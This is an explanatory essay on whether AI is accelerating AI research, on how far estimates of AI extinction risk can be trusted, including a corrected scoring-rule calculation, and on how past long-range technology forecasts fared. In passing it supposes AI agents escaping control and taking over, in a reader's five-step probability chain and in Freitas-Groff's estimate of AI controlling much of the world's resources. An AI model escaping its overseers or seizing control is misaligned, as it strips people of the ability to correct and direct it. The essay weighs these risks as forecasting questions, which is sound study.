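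METR (2026) later looked at the code output of Anthropic's staff, who merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The increase in research would be smaller, because researchers also choose problems and interpret results. If coding and the rest of the job count equally, research increased by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Every model METR tried gave a figure above 2, provided the new code was as good as the old.

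Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more cautious. Its first finding on the subject is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and it adds that AI is automating some of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's own capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to extra computing power and organisational investment.

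On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded much less cautious. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. AI was helping researchers to design models, tune their settings, produce training data and find faults, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself.

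These statements could both be true. The October finding covered the whole process up to Argon, the first of the four versions, whereas Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the three that followed. AI could also be a major factor in a laboratory's gains while the overall pace stayed on trend, if other sources of progress were shrinking. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and he had a commercial reason to make his company's progress sound exciting, so the October report is the better evidence.

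METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for an assessment described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, based on a combined index of benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

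The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for well-specified tasks were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust much of METR's assessment without seeing the evidence for it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

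Some of the speed-up may have come from a new way of training models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of its four measures of capability had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that technique, so the steeper line does not by itself show that AI had begun to improve itself.

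### From a doubling to an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising as AI improves. A single doubling of the pace is not enough, because it could be a one-off rise in c in the equation, after which progress continues at a steady but faster rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling is more impressive than it looks. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her calculation begins with the fact that AI improves both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. Suppose each contributes half of ordinary progress. If the pace doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, researchers' discoveries must be coming three times as fast. (Cotra uses a range of two to three.)

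Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up discovery two to three times without more experiments takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up from their internal models at about twelve times.

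Her calculation allows for Hanson's objection and still gives a very large effect, but the result is sensitive to the starting figure. With the same steps, before any allowance for harder ideas, an overall speed-up of 1.3 implies only about 2.6 times the labour, while a speed-up of 3 implies 25 times. METR considered both speed-ups plausible, so the evidence is consistent with AI being anything from a useful assistant to a technology that transforms research. The close match with the staff's own figure is mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

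Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on there being no bottleneck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is limited evidence against the sceptics' position, because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, and because a laboratory may discover a bottleneck only when it reaches it.

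If AI lacked judgement about experiments, that would be a bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every test. At least two of the 24 human experts recruited worked on each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard. An AI that reaches the same score with half the experimental computing power counts as having twice the "taste".

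Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using less than half as much computing power as the best experts (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. If this carries over to real projects, chips will hold back automated research less than sceptics expect, because AI will waste less computing power on uninformative experiments. But the experts and the AI both started from a problem someone else had chosen, and deciding what is worth working on is a large part of research.

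Jaffe and Sherburn's trend depends on how the results are measured. Measured by computing power saved, the best models' taste doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since, which a forecaster would read as the start of an explosion. Measured by final scores, the same models show a steady doubling every 14.6 months. Both can be true if extra experiments add very little to a score near the top, because a small gain in score then represents a large saving in computing power.

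The measurements have been higher than some forecasters expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

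Mowshowitz puts the doubling several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. In that scenario, AI triples the pace of algorithmic improvement in January 2027. By Cotra's calculation, Anthropic may have been close to that by October 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast in the wrong direction in December 2025, when it decided to expect less help from AI. The rest of the scenario may still not come true on time, because the jump from a threefold speed-up to superintelligence within a year depends on a much higher multiplier, which nobody has yet observed.

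## The view that such probabilities have no sound basis

The AI Futures Project had to guess how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. Yudkowsky's estimate of a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI and MacAskill's estimate of a 1% to 40% chance of an AI takeover also rest on guesswork. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such numbers.

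They are mainly concerned with forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind researchers making these forecasts or companies using them. But a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may not share its fears. They think it owes those people an explanation rather than just a probability. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence.

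### Cases, models and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three things that can support a probability: past cases, a trusted model and the forecaster's judgment.

To estimate the chance that a driver will crash this year, insurers count how often similar drivers have crashed. The similar drivers are the reference class, and their crash rate is the base rate. But every driver belongs to many classes. She may be a Londoner, a 24-year-old and the owner of a sports car, and each of these groups crashes at a different rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference-class problem.

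Choosing a reference class, the set of past events used to estimate a probability, is a mild problem for car insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the choice might change the estimate by 20%. The problem is worse in politics, where one event can fit several classes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that these cases differ only in degree, since no event has one correct reference class.

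Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish predicting one case from predicting many at once. Making many predictions eases the reference class problem, but the problem remains for a single event such as extinction.

A model can supply a probability without any past cases. In a story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the burglar is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them.

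Estimates of the risk from asteroids combine past cases with a model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often very large asteroids hit without having seen one do so. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, show how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because the system is purely physical. For AI, the unknowns are what people will invent and how they will govern it. The closest thing to a physical model is a calculation like Moravec's of the brain's computing power, which gives no information about loss of control.

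A reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. An asteroid's path does not depend on what people do, so its risk has a clear meaning before anyone tries to deflect it. AI exists only because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it useful. A 10% forecast might therefore mean 10% if nobody takes further precautions, or 10% after governments have reacted to the forecast. A forecaster can remove much of this ambiguity by saying which she means.

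Another reader did try to build a model. He multiplied five probabilities, each of them a judgment: 95% that people build human-level AI this century, 65% that they build powerful agents before controlling them becomes easy, 20% that control then fails, 50% that the agents are able to take over, and 15% that no friendly AI stops them. The result is about a 0.9% chance of a takeover. Someone who judged the last three to be 40%, 75% and 30% would get 5.6% by the same method.

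Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on judgment still needs past cases or a model, and that she is only excused from explaining how she used them. In the 2022 tournament they discuss, well-informed people's estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Whether skill carries over

A forecaster who cannot explain her probability might still defend it by citing her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record would not persuade anybody.

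According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risks. Picking out the most accurate forecasters would therefore not have shown whether the high or the low estimates of those risks were better. This result rests on only 38 questions. The accurate forecasters may also have been better at judging the risk of extinction, but nobody can tell from their answers.

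### Can anyone detect an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the true probabilities. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say the accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of the better average.

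Write ε for the 1% floor. The forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below ε. On such a question, the expected penalty for saying ε instead of p is

logarithmic score: p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Brier score: (ε − p)²

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which the forecasters agree, the penalty is about ε²/4 = 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and ε³/3 = 0.00000033 for the Brier score. Gaps this small can be detected only if luck has very little effect on the average scores.

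In Narayanan and Kapoor's setup, the two forecasters answer different questions, so each has her own luck. If v is the variance of a single score, the difference between their averages over N questions has variance 2v/N. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the gap must be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

N = 1.645² × 2v / gap²

The variance of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor used about 0.1 for both. The accurate forecaster then needs about 2 billion questions under the logarithmic score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. Their estimate of a trillion for the Brier score is about right, but their estimate of a hundred million for the logarithmic score is about twenty times too low, because they worked only with powers of ε and left out the constants.

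The numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. One may do worse simply because more of her long shots came in. The usual remedy is to give both the same questions and look at the difference in their scores on each, which is how Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compare forecasters of baseball and the weather. Most of the luck then cancels. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the variance of the difference on one event as

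p(1 − p)(Δ₁ − Δ₀)²

where Δ₁ is the difference in scores if the event happens and Δ₀ the difference if it does not. It is zero whenever the forecasters agree. Averaged over all questions, it is about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. Since this is already the variance of a difference, it replaces 2v in the formula for N:

logarithmic score: N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

Brier score: N = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000

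| Score | Average gap | Narayanan and Kapoor's figure | Different questions, recalculated | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

The figures for the same questions are slightly too low because the formula assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when so few events happen. Of 108,000 questions, only about 1,080 would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. Calculating the odds of each possible number of rare events raises the figures to about 140,000 and 100,000. In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) proves more generally that the effective sample size for forecasts of extreme outcomes is the number of rare events, not the number of forecasts.

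Nobody will set 100,000 questions, since the 2022 tournament had only 172. But an organiser could leave out the 99% on which both forecasters give the same answer. About 1,400 questions on which they disagree would be enough for the logarithmic score, and about 1,000 for the Brier score. That would be a lot of work, but not an unreasonable amount.

Large exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose the cautious forecaster says 1% for 300 unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so her forecasts would look much too high. To catch someone who said one in 10,000, an organiser would need about 30,000 events.

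So exaggeration of rare risks can be detected in principle, given enough comparable events. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction, but the reason is the lack of comparable events rather than the weakness of scoring rules. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of floods and coups may not exaggerate the risk from AI, and vice versa.

### Which mistake a record hides

Narayanan and Kapoor think scoring penalizes underestimates much more severely than overestimates, since the logarithmic score is infinite when something happens that the forecaster had ruled out. The asymmetry also holds in less extreme cases. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for forecasting one in a million when the true probability is 1% is about eight times the penalty for forecasting 1% when the true probability is one in a million. The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes almost equally.

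But the forecaster who says one in a million has the better score under either rule until the event happens, whether she is right or not. Coelho shows that when rare events are scarce, the less cautious forecaster will often come out significantly better on a standard statistical test, regardless of which forecaster is actually better. He tried the test on models of extreme losses for seven stock indices, in windows of 250 trading days. Of the significant results favouring the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) likewise found that overstated risks are much easier to detect than understated ones. A record without catastrophes therefore makes low estimates of catastrophe look good, which is the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument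 suggests.

They have another reason to think scoring pushes estimates up. A forecaster who is unsure of a probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the values she considers possible, but they suggest that the median may be closer to what she believes. If she thinks 10%, 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, the median is 1% and the mean is 3.7%. But across many unrelated events like this, 3.7% would happen, so the mean is the calibrated answer and reporting it is not an exaggeration.

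### Building reference classes anyway

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that superhuman AI has no precedent. He used the closest reference classes he could find to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly arrived, more capable one | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
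| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |

Even within one class, Freitas-Groff's estimate depends on which species he counts. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests 50% if humans are the only comparable case. If he includes all eight species of great ape, the average is about 6%, because as far as he knows the other seven have wiped out no other species. Across some 450 species of primate, the average is 0.1%. The result also depends on how he combines estimates. His 6.7% for the whole class falls to 0.5% if he uses a geometric mean, which gives small figures more influence.

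The estimate from earlier inventions has a different weakness, because none of them has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a formula that starts by assuming half an extinction in one imaginary trial, so n inventions without an extinction give a chance of 0.5/(n + 1). Counting seven broad kinds of invention would give about 6%, and counting eighty separate ones about 0.6%. Another common formula starts with one extinction in two trials and gives nearly twice as much, and the data can't be used to determine which formula is right.

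Freitas-Groff's overall estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 run from one in 10,000 to one in six, a factor of about 1,700. He calls the estimates rough and says they required many judgment calls. He also estimated that AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources. This suggests that people are much more likely to lose control of a good deal of the world than to die out.

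Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that a range this wide proves their point. A policy that halved the risk would remove about 8 percentage points at the top of the range and 0.005 at the bottom, and no government would spend the same amount on both reductions. But the range does exclude some estimates. Most of the classes don't support a probability of extinction above 50%, let alone 99.5%, and none of his ways of combining them gives a probability as low as one in a million.

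The blogger Scott Alexander puts less trust in base rates. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he observes that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a base rate near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second figure is shaky because fossils rarely show why a species disappeared. Forecasters call this kind of dispute over which comparison to use "reference class tennis". Choosing between the classes takes the same judgment about AI that the base rate was supposed to replace.

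### What a number adds

Molly Hickman, then working at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She thinks probabilities are useful even without a clear reference class, because they let people say what they expect, reason about it and answer for it later. The alternative is to use words such as "unlikely", which people understand very differently. In her view, people who describe a risk in words are also forecasting, but more vaguely.

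Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both say they would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise his estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worrier gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise his estimate only to 10.2%, since he already expects it. The numbers show where the two disagree and which event would bring them closer together.

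The numbers also reveal a contradiction in the sceptic's position that Hickman does not mention. A 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would cause extinction already give a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, ten times his stated total. If he had said "extremely unlikely" both times, nobody would have noticed. This is a good argument for using numbers, but it only shows that they can expose inconsistent beliefs. The worrier's figures are consistent but may still be far too high.

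Some evidence suggests that numbers carry information that words lose. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using words instead of numbers makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and her colleague Jeffrey Friedman said the gains from numbers were especially large for very rare events. However, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* warns that judgments of tiny probabilities are unstable, because people usually treat them as zero but overrate them when asked about them. Geopolitical forecasters also get frequent feedback, which nobody forecasting extinction gets.

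In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander answers the complaint that giving a number implies more knowledge than the forecaster has. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin when you don't know which way it is biased. A probability describes how likely an outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object that these particular probabilities lack evidence. A 50% stated alone does hide that lack of evidence, which is one reason to look for other ways of stating confidence.

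Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50%. Splitting the probability equally gives extinction a half if the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, but a third if they are extinction, survival under human control and survival under AI control. Someone with no knowledge has no basis for choosing between these lists.

### Unreliable numbers and small risks

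The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the results of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that people should therefore go ahead with it. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would not know what to expect, but they would not conclude that it was harmless. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

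Uncertainty about the future lowers the estimated probability of disaster only if the outcome is good by default. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes Alice, who thinks disaster is likely, and Bob, who tells her to lower her estimate because the future is hard to predict. They may agree about how hard it is to predict, but Bob assumes things will go well unless something specific goes wrong, while Alice assumes they will go badly unless something specific goes right. The same uncertainty therefore makes Bob less worried and Alice more worried.

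Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy outright, since they recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. But they also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This bias is plausible. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, on the grounds that those who want to restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it is not evidence of the size of the risk.

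They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. He was happy with policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

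## How long-range technology forecasts have fared

Many long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. Like Farmer and Lafond's cost data, their record comes from a world in which people did the inventing, but it may still show whether long-range forecasters tend to be overconfident and whether they usually expect change too early or too late.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half had arrived on time.

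Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), about 45 forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

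About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright suggests this is because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. That is plausible, but when he wrote, he already knew which trends had lasted. Airliners had also been getting faster for decades, and a forecaster who extended that trend from 1967 would have been badly wrong.

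Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or that they thought most of them likely without being nearly so sure of each. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That covers probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list a probability above 83%.

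If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their mean Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Giving each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Even with 83% for each, they would have scored 0.39. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answering general-knowledge questions were right 70–80% of the time when they claimed to be 90% sure.

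Kahn and Wiener's misses were all innovations they had expected too soon. But every item on the list predicted that something would arrive, so overconfidence alone would produce the same pattern. The list of 25 could help separate the two explanations. If more of those innovations arrived than Kahn and Wiener expected, they were overconfident in general, and if fewer arrived, they expected too much of technology. Albright reviewed only the list of a hundred.

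### Errors in timing

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when an event would happen, while expert panels were best for predicting whether it would happen.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, explain how Shannon Fye and her colleagues scored the dates in technology forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1994 and 2006. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead did, even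 though the rule allowed longer forecasts a larger error in years.

The long-range forecasts therefore had large errors, but they did not clearly tend to be too early or too late. These errors would show overconfidence if the forecasters had thought their dates were accurate to within a few years. A forecaster whose best guess was 2000, but who privately allowed for any date from 1985 to 2030, would not have been overconfident.

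The even split between early and late forecasts may also be misleading. A comparison of timing errors can easily leave out forecasts of events that never happen, because those events have no date, yet these forecasts were the most premature. Lists of predictions also omit the opposite error, when people expect change too late because they fail to foresee an invention. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes how forecasters missed the markets for personal computers, mobile phones and the internet. They had not imagined how falling prices would combine with network effects, by which a phone becomes more useful as more people own one.

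Open Philanthropy commissioned Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts alone, which she completed in 2018. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treats every forecast as a claim that some event will first occur in about a certain year. That doesn't suit a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms would still not make up a significant number of farms by 2000, because it predicts no event.

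The choice of scoring rule matters even for a numerical forecast. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was actually about 370 that year, so the forecast overestimated the rise since 1972 by about a quarter. But the concentration reached 380 only five or six years later, and Fye's rule would count a forecast made 28 years ahead as a success if it missed by that little.

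### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti's own results look far better than 14%. The two, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of what armies would have by 2020. Five authors had made these forecasts between 1991 and 2000, in publications that included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists assessed the forecasts, with at least four scoring each one. On a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), the average score was 0.76.

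The scientists counted a technology as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested and qualified a complete system, put it on sale or used it in the field, even experimentally. A forecast was therefore not marked wrong if the technology arrived early. For example, a 1996 forecast that a certain missile would exist by 2020 would get full marks if the missile was on sale in 2005. The same forecast would fail under Fye's rule, because it was off by fifteen years and the limit is seven. So 76% and 14% are compatible, and neither is the single accuracy rate for long-range forecasting.

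As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to predict than physical technology. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The worst category, at 0.50, was weapons that hit targets in direct view. In that category, the novelist predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while a defence analyst predicted there would be none on aircraft or ground vehicles.

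These results don't show whether the five authors were overconfident, because Kott and Perconti removed the authors' caveats. If an author wrote that a technology might be possible by 2020 given enough progress in research, the scientists scored the statement that it would be available by then. An author who thought each forecast had a 60% chance of coming true, and was right 76% of the time, would have been too cautious.

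Kott and Perconti also mention a study of mental health care in which forecasters considered 18 possible developments in 1981. They predicted that nine would occur within thirty years and nine would not, and they were right about 13. Because they made both kinds of prediction, they couldn't do well just by expecting a lot of change. But someone tossing a coin would have about a 5% chance of getting 13 or more right, so the result is only modest evidence of skill.

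### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In a 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later had volunteers score both sets of predictions. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They judged roughly half the statements right and half wrong.

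The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Thirty-four volunteers rated 105 statements, and according to Slashdot the results were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The raters agreed unanimously on only five statements, and they rated all five false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes.

Most of Kurzweil's predictions were about information technology, the field in which the forecasters studied by Albright and by Kott and Perconti did best. He extended trends in computing that largely held. Many of his wrong predictions were about how people would use computers. He predicted that most meetings and lessons would take place online by 2019. The technology made this possible, but people preferred to meet in person. A year later, the pandemic moved many meetings and lessons online.

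Kurzweil clearly expected change too early, at least for 2019. Some readers suggested that he was right about what would happen but wrong about when. If he was simply ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If he thought progress was twice as fast as it really is, they should be true by 2039, since he would have expected forty years of change in twenty. Either error would run in one direction, so a reader could correct for it. Armstrong instead expected some predictions to be right, some premature and some simply wrong. He also noted that many of them, once true, will stay true, so Kurzweil's score should improve with time whichever explanation is right.

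The scores depend on how strict the raters are. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that vague predictions can be read charitably or uncharitably, and that raters who misunderstand a prediction tend to mark it false, because most random predictions are false. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities for his individual predictions, so although his confident tone suggests that he was overconfident, nobody can calculate by how much.

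### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined predictions of when AI would be as capable as a human. Its database contained 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 included a date. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart.

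Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested two popular jokes about predictions of when AI will arrive. Only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of their own expected death, so the data did not support the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. There was some support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since about a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

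Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. People have often repeated this finding, but it came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used did not record who was an expert. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the groups again:

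| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* attributes this to selection, because people who think AI is close are more likely to work on it. The organisation thinks the resulting bias towards early dates may amount to decades. Selection also limits how much collected forecasts can show about forecasters in general. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* notes that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer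 questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, all of them because the forecaster had expected AI too early. That sounds like strong evidence of a bias, but at that point no prediction could have failed in any other way. A forecast of AI by 1990 fails when 1990 passes without it, while a forecast of AI in 2080 can prove too late only once AI has arrived. The median date in the database was 2030, so in 2012 most of the predictions were still open. (AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later cut the 95 predictions to 65 after corrections, and the median remained 2030.)

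An unbiased forecaster can keep moving a predicted date back. Suppose an invention has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, no matter how long people have waited. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then one half, so a well-informed forecaster would say "about twenty years" every year until it came. A long wait would count against her, because the chance that the invention had still not arrived after sixty years would be only one in eight. By 2012 people had been predicting AI for about that long. But most of the predictions in the database were recent, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found only six from before 1980. Those six were more optimistic than later ones, while a larger early survey was not. The people who went on record early may therefore have been unusually optimistic even for their time.

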